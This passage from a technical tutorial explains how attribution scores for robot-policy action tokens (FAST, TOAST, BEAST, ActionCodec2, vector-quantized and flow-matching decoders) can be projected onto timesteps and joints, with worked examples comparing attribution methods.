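A larger scale would preserve more detail, but doubling the scale roughly doubles the number of distinct integers that the vocabulary must include. In a vocabulary of fixed size, this leaves less room for merged tokens, so sequences get longer.

### One motion, many token sequences

Byte-pair encoding always encodes a given chunk the same way, but other token sequences decode to the same motion. In the two-joint example, ⟨3⟩ ⟨0⟩ ⟨1⟩ ⟨−1⟩ fills the table exactly as ⟨3 0⟩ ⟨1⟩ ⟨−1⟩ does. In *TOAST*, Shirai, Motoda and colleagues (2026) suspected that policies trained on only one of these segmentations learn its token boundaries along with the motion.

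TOAST keeps FAST's cosine transform and rounding, but replaces byte-pair encoding with a unigram model, which gives each token v a probability p(v) and each sequence the product of its tokens' probabilities. For each training chunk, the model finds up to 64 of the most probable sequences t¹, …, tⁿ that encode the same integers q, and picks one at random with probability

$$P(t^i \mid q) \approx \frac{P(t^i)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(t^j)^{\alpha}}$$

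A small α makes the choice more even and a large one favours the most probable sequence. Shirai and colleagues set α to 0.1 in simulation and 0.5 on a real robot. The sampling takes place only during training. When the robot runs, the policy generates one sequence greedily. The table gives success rates on LIBERO in percent:

| Share of training data | TOAST | Same tokenizer, no sampling | FAST, same data and vocabulary size |
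|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| 1/4 | 75.3 | 69.8 | 71.3 |
| 1/16 | 42.8 | 36.0 | 34.4 |

Sampling made no significant difference with the full dataset, but helped more as data became scarcer. On four real-robot tasks with 60 to 200 demonstrations each, the mean success rate was 50.8% with sampling and 35.0% without.

TOAST also flattens the table differently, listing all frequencies of joint 1 before those of joint 2. Most merged tokens should then cover a single joint, which would make it much easier to tell which joint a token's score concerns. Pertsch and colleagues rejected this order because predicting the low frequencies first gave more stable motion. Shirai and colleagues compared the two orders on LIBERO and found that they performed about equally well with all the data (91.4% and 91.3%), while the joint-by-joint order did better with a sixteenth of it (42.8% against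 36.0%). Using tokens that are easier to attribute therefore didn't make the policy worse on that benchmark.

The most important result for attribution concerns the training loss, which is lower when the policy gives the target tokens more probability. For held-out chunks, Shirai and colleagues compared the loss on the standard segmentation with the average loss on 63 alternatives. Policies trained without sampling had a much higher loss on the alternatives, even though the motion was identical. Sampling reduced the gap to nearly zero. A token's log-probability in an ordinary FAST policy therefore depends on both the motion and the segmentation, and an attribution score based on it can too.

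How the researcher obtained the coefficient scores determines whether this dependence on segmentation remains after projection. Each coefficient's contribution to the motion is the same for every segmentation, because they all decode to the same coefficient table. Differences between averaged coefficient tables also don't depend on how any particular sequence is segmented, since sequences that decode to the same table count equally.

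Divided token scores do depend on the segmentation. The handle's score for ⟨3 0⟩ is 0.69. If the policy generated the same integers as ⟨3⟩ ⟨0⟩, with the same probabilities for the integers, the handle's score would be 0 for ⟨3⟩ and 0.69 for ⟨0⟩. Splitting each token's score equally would give each joint half of the credit under the first segmentation but give joint 2 all of it under the second, and the projected maps would differ in the same way. TOAST's training doesn't rule this out, because two segmentations can have the same loss while the policy relies on different parts of the image for each. Comparing the projected maps for several segmentations of one motion would show whether the policy does this.

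## How other fixed codes spread a token over timesteps and joints

If FAST didn't merge coefficients, each token would stand for exactly one, but its credit would still cover almost the whole chunk, because each coefficient scales a cosine that extends that far. Linearity makes the projection exact, but the credit can still be spread over many cells. The cells a token can influence depend on the basis, the fixed patterns that the decoder adds up, and some fixed codes use bases that locate credit much better than cosines.

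Every linear decoder has the form

$$A_{t,d} = m_{t,d} + \sum_n J_{(t,d),n}\, c_n$$

where m is a constant offset and c_n is the value of one symbol, such as a bin centre or a coefficient. The nonzero entries in column n of J mark the cells that symbol n can change.

### From one cell to the whole chunk

With binning, A_{t,d} is the centre of the bin its token indexes, so each column of J has a single nonzero entry. A cosine coefficient changes one dimension at every timestep except any where its cosine is zero.

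B-splines lie in between. They are smooth curves that a few numbers, called control points, pull into shape. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *BEAST*, fit one such curve to each action dimension, round every control point to one of 256 values and use the result as a token. The decoder computes

$$A_{t,d} = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \Phi_n^P(u_t)\, c_{n,d}$$

in normalized units, where u_t is the timestep rescaled to run from 0 to 1, N is the number of control points per dimension and P is the degree of the spline. The weights Φ come from a recursion over a list of times k₀, k₁, … called knots. At degree 0, Φ_n is 1 between knots k_n and k_{n+1} and 0 elsewhere. Each higher degree q blends two neighbouring functions:

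$$\Phi_n^q(u) = \frac{u-k_n}{k_{n+q}-k_n}\,\Phi_n^{q-1}(u) + \frac{k_{n+q+1}-u}{k_{n+q+1}-k_{n+1}}\,\Phi_{n+1}^{q-1}(u)$$

Each blend extends the function by one interval, so at degree P a control point influences at most P + 1 intervals between knots. Binning is the degree-0 case with one control point per timestep.

A principal component is a pattern over the entire chunk, learned from the correlations in training data. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction Error*, flatten chunks of 16 timesteps by 7 dimensions into 112 numbers, standardize them, and keep K = 14 components. Their decoder is

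$$A_{t,d} = \mu_{t,d} + \sigma_{t,d} \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_{k,(t,d)}\, c_k$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each cell in the training data and b_k is the k-th component. Nothing restricts b_k to one dimension. If the wrist and the shoulder usually move together in the demonstrations, one component will move both.

The table compares how the codes spread the effect of raising one symbol by 1 over a chunk of two joints and eight timesteps. The component shown is invented and moves joint 2 in the opposite direction to joint 1. The table omits the constants μ and σ.

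| Symbol | t = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin for t = 3, joint 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third of six control points, degree 2, joint 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Second of three control points, degree 2, joint 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Cosine coefficient 1, joint 1 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.42 | −0.49 |
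| Principal component, joint 1 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.22 | −0.33 | −0.39 |
| Principal component, joint 2 | −0.29 | −0.25 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

A spline's weights fade towards its edges, so counting every nonzero cell overstates its reach. The last column below therefore gives the smallest number of cells that together account for 90% of the squared change.

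| Symbol | Cells changed, of 16 | Cells holding 90% of the squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Bin | 1 | 1 |
| Control point, one of six | 5 | 2 |
| Control point, one of three | 6 | 5 |
| Cosine coefficient | 8 | 5 |
| Principal component | 16 | 10 |

A wide column makes the credit map more sensitive to errors. With principal components, moving joint 1 alone requires several components whose effects on joint 2 cancel, so an error in one component's score assigns credit to a joint that the input never affected. Yang and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism explains why principal components reconstructed motion worse than cosines under very coarse rounding.

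### How local BEAST is in practice

BEAST avoids two problems that FAST has. Every chunk has the same number of tokens, and each token encodes one control point of one dimension, so token i (counted from zero) always belongs to control point ⌊i/D⌋ of dimension (i mod D) + 1. Replacing a token can't shift the others. The spline weights are also never negative and sum to 1 at each timestep, so each command is a weighted average of a few control points. Timing therefore doesn't depend on large contributions cancelling, as it does with FAST's cosines.

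How many timesteps a control point affects depends on the number of control points, N, and the degree of the spline, P. The curve has N − P intervals between distinct knots. The example code on the *BEAST* project page of Zhou and colleagues describes 50 timesteps with 20 control points and degree 3. This gives 17 intervals, and a control point in the middle of the chunk changes 11 or 12 timesteps. Shirai and colleagues used five control points and degree 4 when they ran BEAST on LIBERO. That leaves only one interval, so every control point influences the whole chunk, even though the code uses B-splines.

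More control points give more precise credit but longer sequences. Zhou and colleagues varied the number for 20-step chunks on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot attempts five instructions in a row. The robot completed an average of 3.88 instructions with five control points, 4.43 with ten and 4.32 with twenty. Going from ten to twenty would make credit considerably more local, but it would also double the number of tokens and slightly reduce performance. The degree matters too, and it can differ between dimensions. *LAST* (2026) uses degree 4 for position and rotation but degree 0 for the gripper, where each control point holds one value for a fixed stretch of time and doesn't overlap with its neighbours.

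Even a local spline limits what a credit map can show. Six control points can't produce a change at only one of eight timesteps, so the map will look smooth whether or not the input's influence on the demonstrated motion was brief. Nor is the encoder as local as the decoder. It finds the control points by regularized least squares,

$$c = (\Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I)^{-1}\Phi^\top a$$

and the inverse matrix generally has no zero entries. A change at one timestep of a demonstration therefore alters all the control points of that dimension a little, though mostly the nearby ones. Because this matrix isn't the transpose of Φ, the shortcut that works for orthonormal cosines fails: gradients convert with Φᵀ and motions with the full expression.

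To avoid jumps between BEAST chunks, Zhou and colleagues set each chunk's first control point to the last action of the previous chunk and fit only the others. At the start of the curve, the first control point has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so the newly predicted tokens have no influence there. The first control point's contribution fades over the first interval, and credit for that contribution belongs to whatever determined the previous chunk.

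### ActionCodec2's motion primitives

Dong and colleagues designed ActionCodec2 so that a robot can execute each action as soon as its tokens arrive. Its basic symbol, a motion primitive, is a fixed relative movement of one coordinate during one timestep, for example 10 mm along the x-axis. An arm that moves at up to 1.2 m/s covers at most 80 mm per axis in one step at 15 Hz. With a tolerance of ε = 5 mm, neighbouring primitives can be 2ε = 10 mm apart, so 17 of them cover −80 to 80 mm. Rotation has three more coordinates, which together specify a single rotation rather than three successive ones.

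The encoder doesn't round each movement separately. It keeps track of where the decoder's reconstruction has got to and picks the primitive that best closes the gap to the next demonstrated position. If ξ_t is the gap before the step, δ_t the demonstrated movement and u_t the primitive, then

$$\xi_{t+1} = \xi_t + \delta_t - u_t$$

In Dong and colleagues' example, a hand moves 3.4 mm in each of three steps. Rounding each step separately would give 0 every time, leaving the reconstruction 10.2 mm behind after three steps. With feedback, the encoder outputs 0, then 10 mm because the gap has grown to 6.8 mm, then 0 again. The reconstructed position is never off by more than 5 mm.

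For a running policy, this gives exact credit at the level of single cells, because each primitive sets one coordinate at one timestep. Interpreting small effects is harder, since feedback also moves influence in time. Suppose the hand moves 2.4 mm per step instead:

| Demonstrated movement per step | Primitives chosen | Decoded position | True position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 mm | 0, 10, 0 | 0, 10, 10 | 3.4, 6.8, 10.2 |
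| 2.4 mm | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 10 | 2.4, 4.8, 7.2 |

If the sight of the cup's handle caused the faster movement, its true effect was 1 mm at each step. In the primitives, this effect appears as 10 mm at the second step and −10 mm at the third. The difference between two decoded positions can be wrong by up to 10 mm, but this error doesn't grow over time. A 10 cm displacement of the hand is therefore measured to within a tenth, while a displacement of a few millimetres may look like a change in timing.

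Dong and colleagues also built a second-order version, in which a primitive specifies a change in velocity. Its decoder adds each change to the current velocity, so a translation primitive affects its coordinate at every later timestep. The decoder also clips requests that exceed its movement limits, and the map is not linear when this happens. Although credit is less localized in this version, it performed best on all three of their simulation benchmarks, with 98.2% success on LIBERO against 96.7% for the first-order version fitted on the same data.

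### Set-BPE and the slots a token fills

One token per primitive would mean 105 tokens per second for seven coordinates at 15 Hz. Set-BPE shortens the sequence by merging primitives that often occur together. It works on sets of primitives, each labelled with its coordinate, so it isn't limited to merging neighbours in a list as ordinary byte-pair encoding is. It first merges primitives within a timestep, such as an upward movement and a rotation about the vertical axis, and then merges across nearby timesteps.

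The decoder fills a grid that has one slot for each coordinate at each timestep. It places each token at the earliest incomplete timestep and fills the token's slots in that timestep and any later ones it covers. The robot can execute a timestep once all its coordinates have values. During generation, a mask allows only tokens that fill the next empty slot and don't overlap with filled ones. Dong and colleagues saw no malformed sequence in 12,510 evaluation episodes.

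With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a tolerance of 5 mm, their general-purpose tokenizer averages 8.8 tokens per second for end-effector commands and 10.8 for joint commands. At 8.8 tokens per second, each token covers about 12 cells on average. The rate depends on the data and the tolerance. It was 12.2 tokens per second on a separate evaluation sample, and on the original data it was 20.7 at a tolerance of 1 mm and 6.8 at 10 mm.

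The share of tokens that cover one or more active timesteps, in percent, shows how much uncertainty about timing the merging introduces:

| Tokenizer and data | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-effector, pretraining | 74.6 | 18.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Joint, pretraining | 71.7 | 19.3 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| End-effector, held-out | 59.9 | 20.7 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| End-effector, second-order, held-out | 71.8 | 17.7 | 2.8 | 7.6 |

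When a first-order token covers one timestep, all its credit belongs to that timestep, and only the split between coordinates is uncertain. Three quarters of end-effector tokens cover one timestep on the pretraining data, but only 60% do on held-out data. Merging across time is optional. Dong and colleagues confined each token to one timestep in two experiments that inserted a new sensor reading after every action. A policy trained this way has exact timing for every token, but its sequences are longer.

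What each token does to the motion is exact by construction, because its slots and their values are known. A score on the token's probability still has to be divided among its primitives, with the same ambiguity as for FAST's merged tokens. The mask provides a partial way out. Every admissible token must fill the next empty slot, so the policy's probabilities for a single token are enough to calculate the expected movement in that slot, in the same way as an expected coefficient. Suppose the next empty slot is the vertical movement z, and the policy has three options:

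| Token | Probability, handle blurred | Probability, handle in view |
|---|---|---|
| z = 10 mm and a rotation | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| z = 10 mm | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| z = 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The handle raises the expected vertical movement from 5 to 8 mm, and no division is needed. Its effect on the rotation is still unknown at this point because two of the tokens leave that slot for a later token to fill. Estimating that effect requires sampling complete sequences, as with FAST.

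Replacing a token is safer than in FAST but can still move other tokens. If three tokens each fill one whole timestep and a researcher replaces the first with a token that fills two, the second token moves to the third timestep and the third token to the fourth. The values stay on the correct coordinates because each primitive carries its own label, whereas in FAST they could end up on other joints. To measure a direct effect without any shift, the researcher has to use a replacement that fills the same slots.

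### From commands to positions

A credit map describes commands, and the question may be about where the hand or the joint ends up. When each command is a movement relative to the previous commanded position, positions are running totals, and so is their credit:

$$S^{\text{position}}_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t} S_s$$

In the cosine example, the handle's scores at four timesteps were −0.01, 0.14, 0.36 and 0.51. If those commands were increments, the handle's effect on position would be −0.01, 0.13, 0.49 and 1.00. Even a binned token, which changes one cell, would then affect the position at every later timestep.

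Shirai and colleagues express every action in a chunk, apart from the gripper, relative to the robot's state when it predicts the chunk, rather than relative to the previous step. Each value is already the total displacement from that state, so adding them up would count the early movements several times. Zhou and colleagues' two-armed ALOHA tasks use absolute joint positions, which don't need summing either.

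Rotations accumulate by matrix multiplication, so their order matters. Suppose an input adds a small turn about the x-axis at the first step, and the hand then turns 90° about the vertical z-axis at the second. In fixed room coordinates, the input's effect on the final orientation is a turn about the y-axis. Summing the scores for each rotation component would credit the x-axis instead. The error is slight when the hand barely turns, so summing is acceptable over a short chunk with little rotation.

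The robot may also execute only part of the chunk. Dong and colleagues' policies in the sensor-feedback experiments generate 20 steps and execute 10 before planning again, so half of each credit map would cover motion that never happens. A cosine coefficient or a principal component affects both halves, so a token can score highly because of its effect on the unexecuted steps. Deleting the rows for those steps after the projection solves this.

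### From the hand to the joints

If the action dimensions are hand coordinates, a credit map with a separate column for each of them still doesn't assign credit to joints. Let θ be the joint angles and x = f(θ) the position of the hand. For small movements,

$$\Delta x \approx K(\theta)\,\Delta\theta, \qquad \Delta\theta \approx K(\theta)^{-1}\Delta x$$

where K contains the derivatives of the hand's position with respect to the joint angles. Roboticists call K the arm's Jacobian; it is unrelated to the decoder's. Finding the angles for a desired hand position is known as inverse kinematics, and it is nonlinear because K changes with the pose.

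In a planar arm with two 1 m links, for example, if the upper arm is horizontal and the forearm points straight up, moving the hand 1 cm outwards turns the elbow by 0.01 rad and leaves the shoulder still. If the upper arm is raised by 45° and the elbow stays at a right angle, the hand is directly above the shoulder, and the same movement turns the shoulder by 0.007 rad and leaves the elbow still. The same credit for the hand command therefore belongs entirely to the elbow in the first pose and entirely to the shoulder in the second.

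An arm with seven joints has one more than it needs to place and orient the hand, so many joint movements produce the same hand movement and K has no inverse. The credit each joint receives then depends on how the controller chooses among those movements. In LIBERO, the controller converts errors in the hand's pose into joint torques, and Dong and colleagues observed that it followed its target less accurately with a heavier load. Assigning credit to each joint in such a system requires a model of the controller and the arm's dynamics, evaluated at the robot's actual pose at each timestep.

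Going from joints to the hand is easier because f has one answer for every pose. Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, did this for policies that output motor torques directly, one set per timestep, with no tokens or chunks. They computed a separate attribution R_i^{(j)} of input i for each joint's torque τ_j, and combined them with an importance factor for each joint:

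$$R_i = \sum_j \alpha_j R_i^{(j)}, \qquad \alpha_j \propto \frac{\Delta p_{t,j}}{\tau_j}$$

Here Δp_{t,j} is how far the hand moves at time t when only torque j acts, calculated from the arm's dynamics and geometry. Without a model of these, every α_j is set to 1. The design makes sense for relevance propagation because, if the relevance for joint j adds up to the size of its torque, multiplying by α_j turns it into a share of the hand's movement.

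Kim and Choi applied three attribution methods to simulated reaching, peg-insertion and door-opening tasks and to a reaching task with a real Baxter robot. As the tasks became more complex, the heatmaps showed more relevance in parts of the image that appeared irrelevant, but the simulated policies still completed all their tasks.

Their factor measures distance but not direction, and they took the absolute value of negative torques before propagating relevance so that positive and negative contributions would not cancel. If one torque moves the hand 2 cm left and another moves it 2 cm right, the inputs behind both therefore receive credit for movement even though the hand stays still. For a policy that commands joints through a linear decoder, a researcher can avoid this by keeping the signs and multiplying each timestep's joint scores by K(θ), which gives a separate score for each direction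 of hand movement as long as the changes are small.

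## Projecting scores through learned, nonlinear decoders

For a fixed code, a researcher can work out in advance which timestep-joint cells a token changes and by how much, provided that any substitute token fills the same slots. In a learned code, a token's effect on the motion depends on the other tokens, so its credit varies with the chunk, the baseline and the attribution method.

### From token index to chunk

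Let k_n be the index of the token at position n. A vector-quantized decoder turns L indices into a chunk as follows:

1. It looks up the codeword c_n stored under index k_n.
2. It combines the codewords into a latent z, the input to the decoder network. Plain vector quantization keeps the codewords side by side. Residual quantization adds them, so z = c₁ + … + c_L.
3. The decoder network g turns z into a normalized command for every cell.
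4. A final rescaling converts the commands to physical units.

Chen and colleagues trained 22 tokenizers with five kinds of quantizer, which differ in the second step:

| Quantizer | Input to the decoder network | What changing one codeword does to that input |
|---|---|---|
| Vector quantization | Separate codewords | Replaces one of them |
| Finite scalar quantization | Separate points on a fixed grid, each converted to a vector | Replaces one of them |
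| Residual quantization | Sum of the codewords | Shifts the sum |
| Normalized residual quantization | Sum of unit-length codewords, each multiplied by a learned scale for its level | Shifts the sum by a scaled amount |
| QinCo | Sum of codewords from codebooks that depend on the earlier tokens | Shifts the sum and changes the later codewords |

In QinCo, the vector that an index stands for depends on the earlier tokens. Replacing the first token therefore changes the later codewords even if their indices stay the same. This change happens inside the decoder, so it is part of the first token's direct effect.

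In all 22 tokenizers, the third step lets any token affect any cell. The transformer decoders compute each timestep from all the quantized vectors, and the other decoders expand a single latent into the whole chunk.

An index has no derivative. Indices 17 and 18 are labels whose codewords may lie far apart, and there is no token 17.5. A codeword is a vector of real numbers, however, and the decoder network is differentiable, so ordinary backpropagation gives the Jacobian

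$$J_{(t,d),n} = \frac{\partial A_{t,d}}{\partial c_n}$$

In residual quantization, all levels have the same Jacobian, because moving any codeword by a given amount moves the sum by that amount. The levels can get different credit only because their codewords differ in size and direction.

Projecting from tokens to motion doesn't require the straight-through estimator, which most vector-quantized models use during training. Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024), in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, split the gradient of the training loss into three factors, for the decoder, quantization and the encoder. The quantization factor has no usable derivative because the nearest codeword changes abruptly as the encoder's output moves. The straight-through estimator replaces this factor with the identity matrix so that the gradient can reach the encoder. The projection needs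 only the decoder's factor, which is an ordinary derivative.

A researcher needs the quantization factor to trace influence the other way, from a demonstrated motion to its tokens, and the result then depends partly on which gradient convention they use. The straight-through estimator passes on the same gradient for every encoder output that maps to a given codeword. Fifty and colleagues' rotation trick rotates and rescales the gradient according to where the output lies relative to the codeword. The two methods produce the same decoded chunk but different encoder gradients.

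### Small moves and jumps

The Jacobian describes how the decoder's output changes when a codeword moves slightly, but a policy can only switch from one codeword to another. Suppose a gripper command equals tanh(3z), where z is 1 for the token that opens the gripper and −1 for the token that closes it. The slope at z = 1 is only 0.03, so multiplying it by the jump of −2 gives a predicted change of −0.06. The command actually changes by −1.99, from fully open to fully closed.

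Training doesn't determine the slope either. The decoder receives only codewords during training, so the loss depends on its output at those points, not on how steeply the output changes around them. If a token's possible values are whole numbers, the decoders z and z + 0.5 sin(2πz) produce identical motions, but their slopes at every codeword are 1 and 4.1, respectively. Trained networks are usually smoother than this, and codewords shift during training, so the network will have processed vectors near their final positions. Still, two decoders can agree on every token sequence and have different Jacobians.

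### Methods for dividing a change among tokens

The following methods compare the chunk's codewords c = (c₁, …, c_L) with baseline codewords c′ and give token n a score R_n for one cell.

**Jacobian projection** multiplies the slope at the actual codewords by the distance from the baseline:

$$R_n = J_{(t,d),n}\,(c_n - c'_n)$$

With a baseline of zero, this is gradient times input. It takes little compute, because one derivative in the direction c_n − c′_n gives a token's scores for all cells at once. But the Jacobian is valid for only one chunk, whereas FAST's projection matrix is the same for every chunk.

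**Integrated gradients** average the slope on the way from the baseline codewords to the actual ones:

$$R_n = (c_n - c'_n)^{\top}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_{t,d}\big(c' + \alpha(c-c')\big)}{\partial c_n}\,d\alpha$$

For the gripper, this gives the full change of −1.99. Completeness still holds, but the scores depend on how the network processes codeword blends that it didn't receive in training.

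**Removal** replaces one codeword with a neutral vector c′_n, such as zero or the average codeword, and decodes again:

$$R_n = g_{t,d}(c) - g_{t,d}\big(c_{[c_n = c'_n]}\big)$$

**A donor swap** uses the codeword at the same position in another chunk. Averaging over M donors makes the result less dependent on any one of them:

$$R_n = g_{t,d}(c) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_{t,d}\big(c_{[c_n = c_n^{(m)}]}\big)$$

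The neutral vector is usually not a codeword. Using a donor's codeword avoids this problem, but the resulting combination of codewords may not have appeared in the decoder's training data.

**Shapley values** follow the formula from the first section, where v(S) is now the value of the cell when the tokens in S have their actual codewords and the rest have baseline codewords. Calculating them exactly requires decoding 2^L chunks, which can be reused for every cell. *FASTer* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that its learned decoder takes 2.7 milliseconds to decode a chunk of 21 tokens. At this speed, exact Shapley values would take 94 minutes for 21 tokens and 0.7 seconds for 8.

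### Two tokens that multiply

Suppose a residual code has two levels, with codewords c₁ = (2, 0) and c₂ = (0, 3). The decoder network receives their sum, z = (2, 3), and computes one cell as

$$a = z_1 z_2 = 6$$

The first token might set the size of a wrist movement, and the second might set how much of that movement falls in this timestep. The codewords add, but their effects on the cell multiply. The methods give these scores:

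| Method | z₁ | z₂ | Sum | z₁ | z₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | | 1 | 1 | |
| Jacobian projection | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Removal | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Actual change in the cell | | | 6 | | | 5 |

The cell rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 6 at (2, 3). Removing either token returns it to 0, so removal attributes the full change of 6 to each token. Gradient times input does the same, because the slopes at (2, 3) are 3 for z₁ and 2 for z₂. Along the straight path from the baseline, the slopes average 1.5 and 1, so integrated gradients give each token 3. Shapley values also give each token 3, because each contributes 0 when added first and 6 when added second.

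With the baseline (1, 1), the cell rises from 1 to 6. The slopes now average 2 and 1.5 along the path, and multiplying them by the distances 1 and 2 gives scores of 2 and 3. For Shapley values, the first token contributes 1 or 3, depending on the order, and the second contributes 2 or 4, so the averages are again 2 and 3. The decoded motion and the tokens are unchanged, but the second token now gets more credit than the first.

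The disagreement comes from the interaction, the part of the change that appears only when both tokens differ from the baseline. For tokens n and m, it is

$$I_{nm} = g(c) - g\big(c_{[c_n=c'_n]}\big) - g\big(c_{[c_m=c'_m]}\big) + g\big(c_{[c_n=c'_n,\;c_m=c'_m]}\big)$$

With the baseline (0, 0), the interaction accounts for all 6 units. With (1, 1), the first token alone accounts for 1 unit, the second alone for 2, and the interaction for the remaining 2. Removal counts the interaction twice, while integrated gradients and Shapley values divide it equally. These last two methods would disagree if the cell were z₁z₂². From (0, 0), integrated gradients would give 6 and 12, and Shapley values would give 9 and 9.

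An interaction can also be negative. Suppose the cell is the larger of two tokens' values, and both values equal 1. Removing either token leaves the cell at 1, so each gets a removal score of 0, even though removing both lowers the cell by 1. Low removal scores can therefore mean that two tokens carry the same information.

Nothing in the decoder determines how to divide an interaction among tokens, so it is clearer to report the interaction separately. For a 21-token code, computing the removal scores and all pairwise interactions requires decoding 232 chunks, which would take about 0.6 seconds at the speed Liu and colleagues measured. This would still leave out interactions among three or more tokens.

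### From an image region to the motion

With a linear decoder, a researcher can average the codewords over the policy's possible outputs and then decode the average. This doesn't work when tokens interact. In the product example, suppose the policy always outputs (2, 3) when the cup's handle is blurred, but outputs (2, 3) half the time and (−2, −3) the other half when the handle is in view. The cell is 6 in every case, so the handle has no effect on it. But averaging the outputs with the handle in view gives (0, 0), which decodes to 0, so the handle appears to lower the cell by 6. Projecting the change in the average codewords through the Jacobian at (2, 3) gives −12.

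The correct order is to decode each sampled sequence and then average the chunks:

$$\bar A_{t,d}(x) = \sum_{k} P(k \mid x)\; g_{t,d}\big(c(k)\big)$$

The sum runs over complete token sequences k, and c(k) denotes their codewords. The handle's effect on the cell, including its effect through later tokens, is the difference between this average with and without the handle. Decoding adds little time to sampling. In the single-arm policy of Liu and colleagues, it takes 2.7 of the 112 milliseconds needed to produce a chunk. A researcher who wants to know only when and where an image region affected the motion therefore does not need token scores.

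The methods for dividing credit help explain which tokens carried the handle's influence. The natural baseline for this is the token sequence the policy generates with the handle blurred, because the scores from a complete method then add up to the handle's effect on the motion. Tokens that are the same in both sequences get no credit. If only one token differs, removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give it the entire change, so the choice of method matters only when several tokens differ.

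Other baselines answer different questions:

- **A zero vector** has a clear meaning at the later levels of a residual code, where it stands for no further correction. At the first level, it leaves a set of corrections with nothing to correct.
- **An average codeword** keeps the network's input at a typical size, but averaging the codewords for left and right may give a vector that stands for neither.
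- **The tokens of a motionless chunk** compare the motion with holding still. The complete baseline decodes to a sensible motion, but mixtures of its tokens with the actual ones may not.
- **Donor tokens** compare the motion with whatever the donors were doing. Donors from the same task will usually give smaller scores than donors from all tasks.

### Token combinations outside the demonstrations

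Removal, swaps and Shapley values all decode token sequences that may not occur in the training data, and so do policies. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, each chunk has eight tokens with 128 possible values each, which allows about 7 × 10¹⁶ sequences. They trained a policy for each of the 22 tokenizers on each of three Robomimic benchmark tasks, giving 66 combinations. In two of these, the tokenizer had collapsed to two distinct sequences. In the others, at least 96.2% of greedy predictions on held-out demonstrations differed from the demonstrated action's encoding. Many sequences generated during operation also began with token combinations absent from the encoded demonstrations.

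Chen and colleagues use a simple construction to prove that training puts no limit on the decoded error of such sequences, as mentioned earlier. Take a trained decoder 𝒟 and leave its output unchanged for every sequence C that encodes a demonstration. For every other sequence, add a fixed pattern u multiplied by a number R:

$$\mathcal{D}_R(C) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{D}(C) & \text{if } C \text{ encodes a demonstration} \\ \mathcal{D}(C) + R\,u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

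The tokenizer's reconstruction loss doesn't change, because training never decodes the altered sequences. The policy's loss doesn't change either, because it depends only on token probabilities. But the error on unseen sequences grows without limit as R increases.

The same construction applies to attribution scores. If replacing a token produces an unseen sequence, the token's removal score in any cell where u is nonzero can take any value, depending on R. The score is still correct for that decoder, but it may reflect behaviour that the demonstrations did not shape. A limit on the output range bounds the scores only loosely, so if commands must stay between −1 and 1, no score can exceed 2. The safest substitutions produce sequences that encode a demonstration, because these decode to that demonstration's motion within the reconstruction error.

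In practice, unseen sequences often decode well. When Chen and colleagues restricted policies to sequences from the encoded training data, action error rose in 64 of the 66 combinations, and the two exceptions were the collapsed ones. Task success fell in 53, by an average of 15 to 20 percentage points depending on the task. The unseen sequences that these policies would otherwise have generated were evidently better than the nearest ones from the training data. This supports using policy-generated sequences as baselines and donors. It is weaker support for arbitrary swaps, which can produce combinations that the policy would never generate.

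ProAct, a training method from the same study, makes decoders more tolerant of wrong tokens. One of its two parts, Token Perturbation, replaces some tokens with near neighbours and trains the decoder to reproduce the original motion. On its own, it raised average success on Robomimic from 65.4% to 72.0% when the robot executed four steps of each chunk. Token Perturbation should also lower the removal and swap scores for neighbouring tokens, because the decoder learns to compensate for those substitutions. A low score would then reflect this tolerance and wouldn't mean the token is irrelevant to the motion.

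### Donor swaps and removals in CATOK

The most direct published test of what individual codewords do comes from *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026), which introduces the tokenizer CATOK. For LIBERO, it encodes 20 timesteps of seven action dimensions as 16 tokens. Its decoder begins with random noise x₀ and moves it towards a chunk along a path from t = 0 to t = 1:

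$$A = x_0 + \int_0^1 v\big(x_t, t \mid \tilde Q_t\big)\,dt$$

The network v computes the direction of movement at time t from the current state x_t and the codewords Q̃_t, the first ⌊16t⌋ of which the decoder has replaced with zeros. The first token therefore guides only the first sixteenth of the path, while the last token guides all of it. This schedule is meant to make early tokens describe the overall motion and later ones refine it.

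One experiment replaced the token at each position with the corresponding token from another chunk, kept the other tokens fixed, and measured how far the result departed from the original reconstruction. Another set one codeword at a time to zero. Both measure direct effects, because no policy regenerates the later tokens. Removing early tokens mainly changed the gripper and other coarse features of the task's state, and removing late tokens mainly changed fine detail in the joints and the trajectory.

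The removal results are a rough guide to which action dimensions, or columns of the chunk, a token affects, but they don't show which timesteps it affects. A researcher also can't use them as a projection matrix, because a token's effects in a nonlinear decoder can differ between chunks.

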